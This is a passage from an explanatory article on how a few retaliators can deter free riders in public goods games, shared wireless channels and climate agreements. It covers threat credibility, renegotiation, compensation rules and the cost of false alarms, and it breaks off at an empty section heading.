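There is one exception, which occurs when one of the two retaliators starts cheating and the other responds by withholding forever. The greedy player then has nothing to lose by withholding, so it withholds too, and the cheating retaliator suffers as much as if it had faced two honest retaliators. The greedy player supplies the missing deterrent by pursuing its own interest. The group can't count on this if the greedy player leaves or if retaliation stops as soon as the offender complies.

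### Several greedy players

Suppose two of the ten players are greedy and two are retaliators. If each greedy player expects the other to comply, the threat works as before. But if each expects the other to withhold, it also expects the retaliators to withhold whatever it does. Complying would then reduce its earnings by 0.6 in every round and bring no later benefit. So both withhold, and after the first round each earns 3.4 per round instead of the 4 it would earn if both complied. Adding more retaliators lowers these earnings further but gives neither greedy player a reason to comply on its own.

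The retaliators use their whole threat on the first offender, leaving nothing to deter a second. They could avoid this by responding to each offender separately. With four retaliators, two could withhold after each round in which the first greedy player withheld, and the other two could do the same for the second. Each greedy player would then lose 0.72 in discounted terms for every 0.6 it gained, whatever the other did. The number of retaliators required would be about proportional to the number of greedy players. The retaliators would also have to know who broke the rule, which is unnecessary when there is only one threat.

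A group can also tolerate some defectors. FAO describes a group in which players stop cooperating only when at least *M* others have defected. In equilibrium, *M* – 1 players then defect permanently and the rest cooperate, as long as *M* is fairly small. Nobody punishes the existing free riders, but if any cooperator joined them, cooperation would collapse.

In the ten-player public good with δ at 0.9, this arrangement can support as many as seven free riders. The three contributors earn 1.2 each, slightly more than the 1 they would have without the pool, and the free riders earn 2.2. If one of the three withheld, the other two would stop as well. Two retaliators are just enough to deter this, so the threat of retaliation sustains an arrangement in which most members free ride.

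### A resource that can collapse

In the linear public good, every withheld unit does the same damage. Many natural resources instead collapse below a certain level, which can make a few retaliators much more powerful.

Suppose the ten-player pool returns 0.4 per unit as long as it holds at least nine units, and nothing if it holds fewer. The greedy player can withhold without causing a collapse, and earns 4.6. If one retaliator then withholds too, the pool drops to eight units and the greedy player's payoff drops to 1. A single retaliator is now enough to deter the greedy player for any δ above about 0.17. But carrying out the threat destroys the whole return, leaving the eight bystanders who keep contributing with nothing.

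If a resource provides a fixed benefit until it collapses, retaliators can hurt a free rider only if enough of them withhold to make it collapse. Suppose a flood wall protects everyone equally as long as at least *s* of the *n* members help to maintain it. After one member stops, it takes *n* – *s* retaliators to bring the wall down. That is two if the wall needs eight of ten members, and 20 if it needs 80 of 100. The number rises with the group's safety margin, so a group that keeps a margin for emergencies also protects free riders from retaliation.

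Collapse can also be irreversible. If a fish stock can't recover, the retaliators can carry out their threat only once, and afterwards the offender has nothing to gain by complying.

### One large retaliator

The threshold is a number of units, and it equals the number of retaliators only because each holds one unit. A retaliator who contributes *w* units and can withhold all of them can reduce the greedy player's payoff by *mw* per round. In the ten-player example, one retaliator with two units can therefore deter a greedy player with one unit.

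A larger retaliator is also harder to deter, because its gain from withholding grows in proportion to what it holds. The other members would have to withhold at least 3.3 units to deter the two-unit retaliator, twice as much as it takes to deter anyone else.

The problem is more serious in the large group. When *m* is 0.04, a retaliator with 27 units could replace the 27 small ones. But if the other 99 members contributed one unit each, the full pool would return only 5.04 units to each member, including the retaliator. It would do better to keep its 27 units. A large retaliator is therefore plausible only if it has a correspondingly large stake in the resource, which equal sharing doesn't give it.

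### Reciprocity in large groups

Researchers studied conditional cooperation in repeated group games long before anyone applied it to radio channels. In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor analysed a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players, some of whom cooperate only if enough others do. He found that cooperation can be an equilibrium without a state to enforce it, even alongside players who always defect, if the players care enough about the future. But each conditional cooperator must be ready to stop if one more cooperator drops out, because otherwise that cooperator could defect without consequences. The partial cooperation that FAO describes has the same structure.

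Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee (1987) argued that when members can't observe one another's contributions perfectly, conditional cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. They also examined central monitoring and federations of smaller groups as alternatives. The formula above leaves out this effect of group size because it assumes that the retaliators see every breach.

Even if reciprocators can hold defectors in check once they are common, they must first become common, and biologists have asked how this happens. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, modelled a large population that forms random groups of *N* in each generation. Each group plays a repeated game, and strategies that earn more leave more offspring. A player's payoff is the average of what it would get in a two-person game with each of the others, so each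 member's influence on the others shrinks as the group grows. The model is therefore closer to the case where *nm* is fixed than to the case where *m* is fixed.

Joshi extended tit for tat to a range of strategies. The "hardest" version continues to cooperate only if all the other members cooperated in the last round, and the "softest" continues if at least one did. None of these strategies can spread in a population of defectors until it exceeds a certain frequency, because a lone reciprocator cooperates in the first round and gets nothing back.

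In one of Joshi's examples, with groups of five and games of five rounds, the softest version needs to make up 4.8 percent of the population and the hardest 54.6 percent. Above its threshold, the hardest version can take over completely, while the softer ones can only coexist with defectors. The hardest version's threshold also rises with group size. With one set of payoffs, it is 30 percent for groups of three, 44 percent for groups of four and, according to Joshi's equations, about 75 percent for groups of ten.

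Group size matters for the softer versions because a reciprocator does better than a defector would in its place only when cooperation would collapse without that player. If a strategy requires five cooperators among the other ten members, a player gains by being a reciprocator only when exactly five of those ten are reciprocators. With fewer, cooperation ends anyway, and with more, it would survive without this player. The maximum chance of having exactly the required number falls as the group grows, from 31 percent when three of six others must cooperate to 27 percent for four of eight and 25 percent for five of ten.

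The best-known negative result comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 paper *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*. In their model, reciprocators compete with players who always defect. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue only if enough others cooperated. Henrich and Boyd (2001) take this result to predict that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten, unless the members are very closely related. They consider it virtually impossible for reciprocity and kinship alone to maintain cooperation in groups of 100 or 1,000.

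This result and the threshold formula, by which two retaliators are enough in a group of ten, rest on different assumptions. The formula assumes seven bystanders who contribute whatever happens. In Boyd and Richerson's model, everyone who isn't a reciprocator is a defector, so a rare reciprocator is usually in a group where nobody else cooperates. Their result is a reason to doubt that retaliators would emerge in a population of defectors, but it doesn't show that they would fail in a group that already cooperates.

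Boyd himself later revised part of the argument. In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) point out that the earlier models underestimated how often relatives end up together, because they drew each group member separately, with a fixed chance of sharing a gene. In populations divided into groups with limited migration, if two members of a group share a gene by descent, others in the group are more likely to share it too. Groups with enough reciprocators to sustain cooperation are therefore more common than average relatedness would suggest.

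For large groups and long games, they derive an approximate minimum for the relatedness *R* that lets rare reciprocators spread:

$$R \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\theta)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{(T-1)\,v_\theta}{-v_0}\right) - \ln(1-\theta)}$$

Here θ is the fraction of the group that must cooperate for reciprocators to continue cooperating, and *T* is the number of rounds. The net benefit of cooperating when exactly that fraction does so is *v*θ, and the cost of cooperating when almost nobody else does is –*v*₀. Group size doesn't appear. If *T* is 100 and the benefit equals the cost, a strategy that requires 40 percent cooperation needs a relatedness of about 0.10, slightly less than that of first cousins. One that requires 80 percent needs about 0.26, roughly that of half-siblings.

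Tolerant strategies therefore spread more easily but leave room for many free riders. Boyd and colleagues give the example of American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They doubt that this kind of reciprocity could explain warfare among the Turkana of East Africa, in which nearly all men take part without formal coercion. They think punishment of those who refuse is a more likely explanation.

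The earlier models also assume that a player either cooperates fully or defects fully. Takezawa and Price (2010) questioned this in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, where reciprocators can contribute any amount. According to the abstract of a talk Takezawa gave on the model, these reciprocators adjust their contribution to the average contribution of the other members. They have a much larger basin of attraction, so they can succeed from a much wider range of starting frequencies, particularly when the marginal return is high. But they can realistically invade a population of defectors only when the return is close to its maximum, so Takezawa and Price conclude that continuous reciprocity has the advantage in large groups only under unusual circumstances.

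Gradual reciprocity is also a weaker deterrent when there are many bystanders. Suppose that each retaliator in the ten-player example contributes the average of what the other nine contributed in the previous round. When the greedy player withholds, each retaliator at first withholds only a ninth of a unit, and the bystanders' steady contributions then keep the average high. Two such retaliators eventually withhold a total of a quarter of a unit per round, which lowers the greedy player's payoff by 0.1, less than the 0.6 gained by withholding. It takes seven of them to deter the greedy player, compared with two who withhold everything.

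## Is the threat believable, and which outcomes can it sustain?

Two retaliators can restrain a greedy player in a group of ten, but only if that player expects them to carry out their threat. The player may doubt that they will, because retaliating can leave them worse off too. The doubt disappears if the punisher can commit to punishing in advance, as the network manager does in Park and van der Schaar's model.

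### A manager that commits to jam

The manager announces a rule for jamming the slotted channel, the users choose their transmission rates, and the manager then observes those rates and jams as the rule prescribes. The rule starts from a target rate *p̃* for each user. The manager works out how far each user is above or below its target, as a fraction of that target, and adds up the results. The total, trimmed to lie between 0 and 1, is the probability *p*₀ with which the manager transmits:

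$$p_0 = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i-\tilde p_i}{\tilde p_i}\right\}\right\}$$

Park and van der Schaar call a rule of this kind an intervention function. To see why it works, suppose that all users but one keep to their targets. If the remaining user transmits less than its target, the manager stays silent and the user's success rate rises in proportion to its own rate, so it has no reason to stay below the target. Between the target and twice the target, the manager is silent with probability 2 – *p*ᵢ/*p̃*ᵢ, and the user's success rate is

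$$S\left(2p_i-\frac{p_i^2}{\tilde p_i}\right)$$

Here *S* is the probability that all the other users are silent. The slope of this expression is proportional to 1 – *p*ᵢ/*p̃*ᵢ, which is zero at the target and negative above it. If a user transmits at twice its target rate or more, the manager jams every slot and the user gets nothing. Each user's best rate is therefore its target as long as the others keep to theirs, so the targets form a Nash equilibrium. The total excess is zero at this equilibrium, so the manager never transmits.

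The table shows what happens when one of ten users, each with a target of 0.1, changes its rate. All columns after the first are percentages of slots.

| User's rate | Manager jams | User succeeds | User would succeed without the manager | Each other user succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 0 | 7.7 | 0 |

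A user that moves from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts its own throughput from 0.039 to 0.029. The jamming hurts the other nine users even more, but it never happens if the threat works. By contrast, users pay a charge on transmission even when they comply. This is why, in *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha*, intervention can reach the maximum total benefit when the manager observes rates perfectly, while pricing cannot.

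The rule also works against groups, which matters because a single transmitter may control several "users". If the target is efficient, meaning that no other set of rates would help one user without hurting another, no group can change its rates so that some members gain and none loses. The fair target of one tenth each is efficient.

### When everyone overuses

The same rule creates bad equilibria. Suppose all ten users transmit at 0.125 instead of 0.1. Without a manager this would hardly matter, since each would get a packet through in 3.8 percent of slots instead of 3.9. But the manager adds the ten excesses of 25 percent to get 2.5, so it jams every slot and nobody gets a packet through. No user can end this alone, because even if one stopped transmitting, the total would fall only to 1.25 and the manager would still jam every slot.

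Park and van der Schaar prove that users are stuck in this way whenever, for each user, the others' relative excesses add up to at least 2. With ten equal users, a rate of about 0.122 each is enough.

They also describe a way to bring the rates back down, which works if the users' rates are not too unequal relative to their targets. The manager temporarily measures the users against a higher baseline, so that a user that cuts its rate is jammed less. If each user in the example expects the others to stay at 0.125, one adjustment brings all ten back to 0.1, and the manager can then restore the original rule.

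A user that monopolises the channel can escape punishment. If one of the ten users always transmits and the other nine never do, its excess of 9 cancels their nine shortfalls of 1, so the manager does not punish it. This is an equilibrium too, because the nine would gain nothing by transmitting when every packet they sent would collide. A rule that counted excesses without subtracting shortfalls would eliminate this equilibrium.

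### What the manager needs

The manager needs each user's rate to apply the rule. It can estimate these rates if it can recognise idle slots and identify the sender of each successful packet, because a user's success frequency divided by the frequency of idle slots equals *p*ᵢ/(1 – *p*ᵢ). Under the fair rule, each user succeeds in 3.9 percent of slots and 34.9 percent of slots are idle. The ratio is 0.111, which corresponds to a rate of 0.1.

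If all users have the same target, the manager only needs to know how often slots are idle. When one user moves to 0.15, the share of idle slots falls from 34.9 to 32.9 percent. Park and van der Schaar construct a rule based on this figure alone, and it leads to the same 50 percent jamming without anyone identifying the offender. A user needs even less information, just the rule and its own target, and can tell from the manager's silence that the others are complying.

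The manager must also be unable to withdraw its threat. Once a user has moved to 0.15, jamming half the slots halves everyone's throughput, so a manager that cared about the users and could reconsider would not jam. Users that foresaw this would ignore the threat. A device running a published protocol avoids this problem.

Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users*, point out that an intervention device doesn't need the repeated interaction or patient users that a strategy such as tit for tat may need. They suggest repeated-game strategies as an alternative for networks with no reliable manager. The users then have to monitor and punish each other.

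### Threats without commitment

A selfish player who cannot commit to retaliating will retaliate only if it is in their interest when the time comes. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every threat in it would be worth carrying out, whatever has happened before. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can depend on a bluff, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

The threat to withhold is such a bluff in the ten-player pool that collapses below nine units. If the greedy player withholds, a retaliator that keeps contributing still earns 3.6 per round. If the retaliator withholds too, the pool collapses and it earns 1, so it would withhold only to earn more later. With δ at 0.9, one round of collapse followed by full cooperation is worth 37, slightly more than the 36 it would get by tolerating the greedy player forever. If the greedy player kept withholding for a second round, the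 retaliator would have done better not to punish.

In the ordinary linear public good, the threat is more believable. Suppose the greedy player and two retaliators play grim trigger, the harshest trigger strategy, in which all three withhold forever after a single breach by any of them. The seven bystanders keep contributing. After a breach, each of the three earns 3.8 per round. A retaliator that went back to contributing while the other two withheld would earn 3.2, so it does better to carry out the threat.

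In the channel, grim trigger requires only one retaliator. If the retaliator responds to a breach by transmitting in every slot forever, the greedy player gets 38.7 percent in one round and nothing afterwards. Complying would give it 3.9 percent in every round, so breaching isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.9, or 1 – 1/*n* with *n* players. The retaliator loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because its own packets cannot get through anyway while the greedy player transmits constantly. Unlike the deterrence in Griffin and Kesidis's model, the threat deters a player that cares only about throughput. But if the retaliator carries it out, the eight bystanders also get nothing forever.

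Tit for tat is milder than grim trigger but less believable. With two players and a marginal return of 0.8, each earns 1.6 if both contribute. If only one contributes, it earns 0.8 and the other earns 1.8. If one player withholds once, by mistake or out of greed, and both then follow tit for tat, they take turns withholding because each copies the other's previous move. With δ at 0.9, the injured player then earns a total of 13.3. It would do better to ignore the breach and keep contributing, since cooperation would resume at once and its total would be 16.

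With these payoffs, punishing is worthwhile only for an impatient player, whose discount factor δ is at most 0.25, but the threat deters only if δ is at least 0.25. Tit for tat is therefore subgame-perfect only at δ = 0.25, where the players are indifferent.

### The folk theorem

Believable threats can sustain many outcomes besides the one a designer has in mind. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published a proof. In 1971 James Friedman proved a version with subgame-perfect equilibria. If a feasible set of payoffs gives every player more than a particular Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain those payoffs by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever.

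Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this in 1986 to threats harsher than any equilibrium of the stage game. The other players hold an offender to its minmax payoff for a limited number of rounds, even if this lowers their own payoffs. They are then rewarded with slightly higher payoffs than they would otherwise have earned. A player that shirks its part in the punishment becomes the next target. With three or more players, the scheme generally requires a way to reward one punisher without rewarding everyone equally.

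In the two models of a commons here, Friedman's simpler threat is already the harshest one available if every member is ready to retaliate. If everyone withholds, each player is left with its own unit, and if every device transmits constantly, each gets nothing. The other players cannot reduce anyone's payoff further.

The same threat can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose the ten members of the public good agree to contribute a quarter of a unit each, and to all withhold forever if anyone gives less. Each earns 1.75 per round, compared with the 4 they would earn by contributing everything. A member that withholds gains 0.15 once and loses 0.75 in every later round, so the agreement holds if δ is at least one sixth. Full contribution requires the same patience, because the gain and the loss are both four times as large. Players patient enough to sustain full contribution can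 therefore also get stuck at any lower level.

They can also sustain an unfair division. If nine members contribute and one is permanently exempt, the nine earn 3.6 each and the exempt member earns 4.6. The threat that everyone will withhold is enough to keep the nine contributing if δ is at least 0.19.

Commitment doesn't prevent this either. Park and van der Schaar compare their result to the folk theorem because their manager can sustain any feasible division in which every user gets something. If it set a target of 0.5 for one user and 0.056 for each of the other nine, the favoured user would succeed in 29.9 percent of slots and each of the others in 1.8 percent, with no jamming. A retaliation scheme therefore needs something else, such as an existing rule or a bargain, to make everyone expect the fair outcome. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) makes the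 general point that strategic play can add cooperative equilibria but does not remove equilibria that lead to poor outcomes.

A few retaliators have much less power over how payoffs are divided than a whole group does. With two retaliators and seven bystanders, the greedy player's minmax payoff is 3.8 per round, so no arrangement that gives that player less will hold.

### Why forgiving is tempting

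In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player would abandon a punishment alone, but all the players might still agree to abandon it together. After a breach in the ten-player example, grim trigger gives the greedy player and the two retaliators 3.8 each and each bystander 2.8. If everyone agreed to forget the breach, each of the ten would earn 4. The threat wouldn't deter a greedy player that expects this agreement.

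In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin doubted that players who can talk to one another would go through with a punishment that hurts them all. An equilibrium fails their test, weak renegotiation-proofness, if the play it prescribes after one history is worse for every player than the play it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails because permanent punishment is worse for everyone than permanent cooperation.

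A punishment can pass the test if the punishers gain from it, for example by requiring the offender to make amends. After a breach, *k* retaliators withhold for one round while the offender and everyone else contribute, and then all ten return to full contribution. If the offender withholds again, the punishment restarts. The table applies this to the ten-player public good, with δ at 0.9. The greedy player gains 0.6 from a breach, and each punisher would earn 4 by forgiving it.

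| Retaliators who withhold | Offender's discounted loss | Each punisher's payoff | Does it deter? | Do the punishers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 4.6 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.72 | 4.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.08 | 3.8 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 3.24 | 1.4 | Yes | No |

With exactly two retaliators, the threat both deters and survives renegotiation, because the two would refuse an offer to forget the breach. If a retaliator commits the breach, the greedy player can take its place as a punisher, since punishing pays. In general, the number of retaliators must satisfy

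$$\frac{1-m}{\delta m} \;\leq\; k \;\leq\; \frac{1}{m}$$

The lower limit on the number of retaliators is the deterrence threshold. There is also an upper limit because each additional retaliator reduces what the others earn while punishing. Renegotiation therefore gives a group a reason to use few retaliators. Froyn and Hovi used this idea in a 2008 model of climate treaties that limits how many countries may punish an offender.

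In a large group that divides a fixed return, few numbers of retaliators can satisfy both limits. With 100 members and a marginal return of 0.04, deterrence requires 27 retaliators when δ is 0.9, but punishing is profitable only for at most 25 retaliators. No number satisfies both limits until δ reaches 0.96. This is consistent with *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009), which shows that when countries can choose any level of emissions, an efficient agreement among all of them can always be weakly renegotiation-proof, provided the discount factor is high enough.

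If every other member punishes, the threat is believable only when the group is small enough. Only the offender contributes during the punishment, so each punisher earns 1 + *m*. Forgiving would earn each of them *mn*, which is no higher than 1 + *m* only if *n* is at most 1 + 1/*m*. With a marginal return of 0.4, the threat is believable in a group of three but not in a group of four.

*A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999) uses a similar linear game to prove the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. The limit depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. The public-good formula suggests that full cooperation gains little when the limit is that high. For 200 members to punish believably in this way, *m* must be at most 1/199, and full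 cooperation then raises each member's payoff by only about half a percent.

It is less clear that people reason like this. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) reports a laboratory test of two central predictions from Barrett's model, including that the number of cooperating parties doesn't depend on group size. The results gave the predictions very limited support.

Using fewer punishers also depends on someone continuing to contribute. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) examines this in a public goods game with a fixed end, in which players put down deposits that they get back if they cooperate. If all players stop contributing after a breach, everyone suffers, and in a climate agreement emissions cuts fall to zero. If some keep contributing, the damage is smaller, but the offender benefits from each of their contributions in every round, so the final reward for compliance has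 to be larger. The players who are supposed to keep contributing also need their own incentive, because they would do better by withholding. The models with bystanders avoid this difficulty by assuming that bystanders always contribute.

### Redistributing what everyone owes

In the public good above, even a believable punishment wastes something, because the retaliators' units are missing from the pool for a round. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a rule that keeps the total constant. They call it Linear Compensation. Each player starts with an agreed target, and after each period the players recalculate what everyone owes:

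$$\text{new obligation} = \text{target} + \alpha\,(\text{own shortfall} - \text{average shortfall})$$

A shortfall is how much less a player gave than its current obligation, and giving more earns no credit. The compensation factor α sets how heavily a shortfall counts.

For example, ten countries with equal benefits agree to cut ten units of emissions each, with α = 1.2 and δ = 0.9. One country cuts only five. Its shortfall is 5 units and the average across all ten is 0.5, so next year it owes 15.4 units and the other nine owe 9.4 each. The total is still 100. If all ten comply, everyone's obligation returns to ten the year after.

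In units of marginal cost, the offender saves 5 by falling short but loses a tenth of that through its share of the damage, so it gains at most 4.5. The additional 5.4 units it loses next year count as 4.86 today, more than it gained. Heitzig and colleagues show that an α above 1/δ, or 1.11 here, is sufficient when all players benefit equally.

The rule withstands renegotiation because the other nine countries benefit from the punishment, since each has less to cut while total emissions stay the same. That total already maximises the group's payoff, so any alternative that changed the payoffs would leave at least one country worse off, and that country would object. This requirement is stronger than Farrell and Maskin's weak test because it compares the punishment with every possible alternative, not just with other paths of the same equilibrium. Heitzig and colleagues also prove that no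 group of countries can gain by departing from the rule together.

The Kyoto Protocol had a cruder version. A country that missed its target owed 1.3 times the shortfall on top of its next target, but nobody else's obligation fell. In the example, the offender would owe 16.5 units and the total would rise to 106.5, which is more than is efficient, so all ten countries could gain by agreeing to reduce it. The protocol also gave the other countries no way to respond to one that never made up its shortfall, whereas under Linear Compensation they cut less and less.

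That escalation is the least convincing part of the proposal. Suppose the offender keeps cutting five units a year while the others follow the rule. Its obligation grows each year, and by the twelfth year the other nine owe almost nothing. From the thirteenth year, the rule requires them to emit more than they would have without any agreement. Heitzig and colleagues assume that contributions have no upper or lower bound, which they identify as one of their more critical assumptions. The threat remains believable only if everyone still expects the offender to comply next year, however many years it has refused. Few governments would probably expect that after a decade.

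The rule also requires that all players know one another's contributions and face the same marginal cost. For emissions, equal marginal costs would require an efficient international market in permits. The rule takes the targets as given, so countries would still have to negotiate them. It cannot work in the earlier public good, where each player holds a single unit, because a player that already owes its whole unit cannot owe more.

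Linear Compensation spreads the retaliation across all nine compliant countries, each of which reduces its contribution by only 0.6 units. This makes retaliation credible without relying on a few players, but every country has to follow the rule.

### Why only some players should punish

A mixed response, in which some players punish a breach and others overlook it, can also be stable. Heller and Mohlin (2017) show this in *Observations on Cooperation* for a very large population in which players meet in random pairs. Two players are unlikely to meet again, so a player who is cheated cannot count on a chance to punish the cheater. Instead, each player sees a random sample of a new partner's past actions toward others and uses it to decide whether to cooperate.

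In each meeting, the players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 + *g* and its partner loses *l*. The population also includes a few committed players, who follow fixed strategies regardless of what they earn.

Players who always defect make some simpler schemes fail. In earlier models, cooperation was sustained by the threat of contagion, in which a player who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on. But if even one player always defects, the others have to assume that the contagion has already started, so they stop cooperating.

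Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only one pattern can sustain full cooperation when players see at least two of a partner's past actions and *l* is larger than *g*. Everyone cooperates if they see no defections and defects if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, only some defect.

Players cannot all ignore a single defection for long, or all punish it. If nobody punished it, a player could profit by defecting very rarely. A player that defects once in 100 meetings gains each time, but a partner who sees two of its actions will see two defections only once in 10,000 meetings. If everybody punished it, defection would spread. Each defection appears on average in the samples of two later partners, who would both defect in response. Others would then see those defections and do the same, so the number of defections would double at each step.

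The share *q* of players who punish a single defection settles where defecting and cooperating are equally good responses to it:

$$q = \frac{l\,P_d + g\,(1-P_d)}{k(l+1)}$$

Here *k* is the number of past actions each player sees, not the number of retaliators, and *P*_d is the probability that a partner with one observed defection will defect again. The numerator is what a player gains by defecting against such a partner. The denominator is what the player would later lose if everyone punished a single defection. On average, *k* future partners would see the defection, and each would reduce the player's payoff by *l* + 1.

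In Heller and Mohlin's example, *g* is 1, *l* is 3 and *k* is 2, and the committed players choose at random. A third of the partners with one observed defection are committed players, who defect half the time, so *P*_d is one sixth. Defecting against such a partner gains 4/3 on average, and the later loss is 8*q*. The two are equal when *q* = 1/6, so one player in six punishes a single defection. Each isolated defection leads to a third of a further defection on average, so the reaction dies out.

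This share is also self-correcting. If fewer than one in six players punish a single defection, these strict players earn more than the lenient ones, because defecting against a suspicious partner brings a gain now and little punishment later. Their share grows until the advantage disappears, and if there are too many of them, they earn less and their share shrinks. Both types can therefore coexist indefinitely without anyone assigning the roles.

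Heller and Mohlin also consider players who can see that someone defected in a past meeting but not who. Each defection then damages the reputation of both players. If deterring a defection required more than half of later partners to respond, each defection would cause more than one further defection. Cooperation survives only if *g* is less than (*l* + 1)/2, as it is in the example. An observer of a single round on the ten-device channel would face a similar problem.

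The result doesn't transfer easily to the linear public good. It depends on *l* being larger than *g*, which makes defecting more tempting against a likely defector than against a cooperator. If *g* is larger, players gain most by defecting against cooperators, and universal defection is the only equilibrium. In a two-player public good, a player gains 1 – *m* by withholding, whatever the other player does, so *g* and *l* are equal. Heller and Mohlin show that in this borderline case cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but only defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning it can resist any small group of newcomers with a different strategy.

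## What happens when retaliators misread what they see?

Most of the threats so far assume players see one another's actions correctly. A retaliator in the channel sees only its own success rate, so it cannot tell whether a greedy player or another retaliator is causing its collisions. Griffin and Kesidis simulated ten devices with one greedy player and two retaliators, each of which assumed it was the only retaliator. They set ρ, the retaliators' reluctance to break the rule, to 0.001. A single retaliator reaches a stable equilibrium at that setting, but the two ended up close to deadlock.

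### How two retaliators deadlock a channel

Suppose the greedy player gives in completely and transmits at the fair rate of 0.1, while the first of two retaliators is still transmitting at 0.2. The second retaliator loses packets to the first, but attributes the whole loss to the greedy player and estimates that player's rate at 0.2. Under the corrected formulas, it responds by transmitting at 0.50. The first retaliator then makes the same mistake and goes to 0.80, the second goes to 0.88, and they settle at about 0.89 each. The table compares this outcome with that of a single retaliator, as percentages of slots.

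| Retaliators (ρ = 0.001) | Greedy player | Each retaliator | Each bystander | All ten devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 8.6 |

By this point the greedy player is transmitting at 0.101, so the retaliators have almost no greed left to punish. They still get about a fair share of packets through, while each of the other eight devices succeeds about once in 1,850 slots.

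When ρ is 0.1, the same misunderstanding fades. A retaliator that estimates the greedy player's rate at 0.2 responds at only 0.13, and the other then responds at 0.11. The rates still cycle, as they do with one retaliator at this setting, but Griffin and Kesidis found that the rates oscillate around nearly fair access. By the formulas, the greedy player and the two retaliators each stay near a quarter of slots, and a bystander succeeds in about 2 percent.

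No single value of ρ works for both one retaliator and two. One retaliator can hold a moderated greedy player steady only if ρ is below about 0.0036, but two retaliators amplify even a small misunderstanding unless ρ is above about 0.015. Griffin and Kesidis suggest adjusting ρ during play but leave that problem for later work.

Each additional retaliator is another device that the others can mistake for a greedy player, and another that overreacts. With eight retaliators, small misunderstandings grow even at ρ = 0.1.

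### What false alarms cost

A false alarm is the detection of a breach that did not happen. Suppose each cooperative round has a probability ε of setting one off, and each alarm leads to *T* rounds of punishment. Cooperation then lasts 1/ε rounds on average before the next punishment, so the share of its time that the group spends punishing is

$$\frac{T}{1/\varepsilon + T} = \frac{\varepsilon T}{1+\varepsilon T}$$

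With ε = 0.05 and *T* = 10, the group spends a third of its time punishing, although nobody has cheated. Under grim trigger, it would cooperate for 20 rounds on average and then stop permanently.

The group spends more time punishing as the number of retaliators grows, if they make mistakes independently and each one's punishment sets off the others. When two retaliators each have a 5 percent error rate, at least one mistakes cooperation for defection in 9.75 percent of cooperative rounds, and the group spends 49 percent of its time punishing. With five retaliators, that share rises to 69 percent.

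A less sensitive trigger causes fewer false alarms but misses more real breaches. Let *d* be the probability that a breach sets off the punishment. A greedy player that complies still faces punishment with probability ε, so the threat deters it only through the difference, *d* – ε. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, from a course at MIT, works out the resulting cost for two partners who see only whether their joint project went well. Applied to the public good, his result means that when the punishment is just severe enough to deter, the greedy player's average payoff falls short of full cooperation by

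$$(1-m)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{d-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a more sensitive trigger raises detection from 50 to 70 percent but also raises false alarms from 5 to 10 percent. The retaliators can then punish more mildly because they catch more breaches. But with *m* at 0.4, the loss still rises from 0.067 to 0.10 per round.

The discount factor does not appear in the formula because, as Wolitzky shows, two effects of patience cancel out. Rarer or shorter punishments, relative to the length of the game, can deter patient players, but these players also care more about each punishment. When punishment falls on everyone, patience therefore does not overcome noise.

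### Why punish when nobody cheated?

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why a group might carry out such punishments knowingly. The players are firms in a cartel, which earn more if they all restrict their output. Every firm sees the market price but knows only its own output. The price falls if a firm secretly overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

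The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all raise output to the one-round Nash equilibrium level for a fixed time, then return to the restricted level. A firm that overproduces gains now but makes such a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war, so every firm complies.

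All the firms can work this out, so they know that a low price means weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, they would start overproducing without risk. No firm gains by staying out of the price war alone, since the higher output is its best response to what the others are doing.

Before Green and Porter's model, economists usually took a sudden fall in prices followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, or that its members were fighting off a new competitor. In the model, such episodes are part of how a working cartel keeps its members cooperating. In one of Green and Porter's examples, each week's price has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week price war. The cartel then cooperates for about 40 weeks at a time and spends a fifth of its time punishing, close to what Porter estimated for a railroad cartel of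 the 1880s.

The model is relevant to a commons because the firms can only retaliate against everyone. Green and Porter assume that the firms sell identical goods and cannot divide the market, so they could not punish a suspected firm separately. But the firms have an advantage over the two retaliators in the channel because all the firms see the same price. They start and end each price war together, and none mistakes another's punishment for a new offence.

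### Choosing the trigger and the punishment

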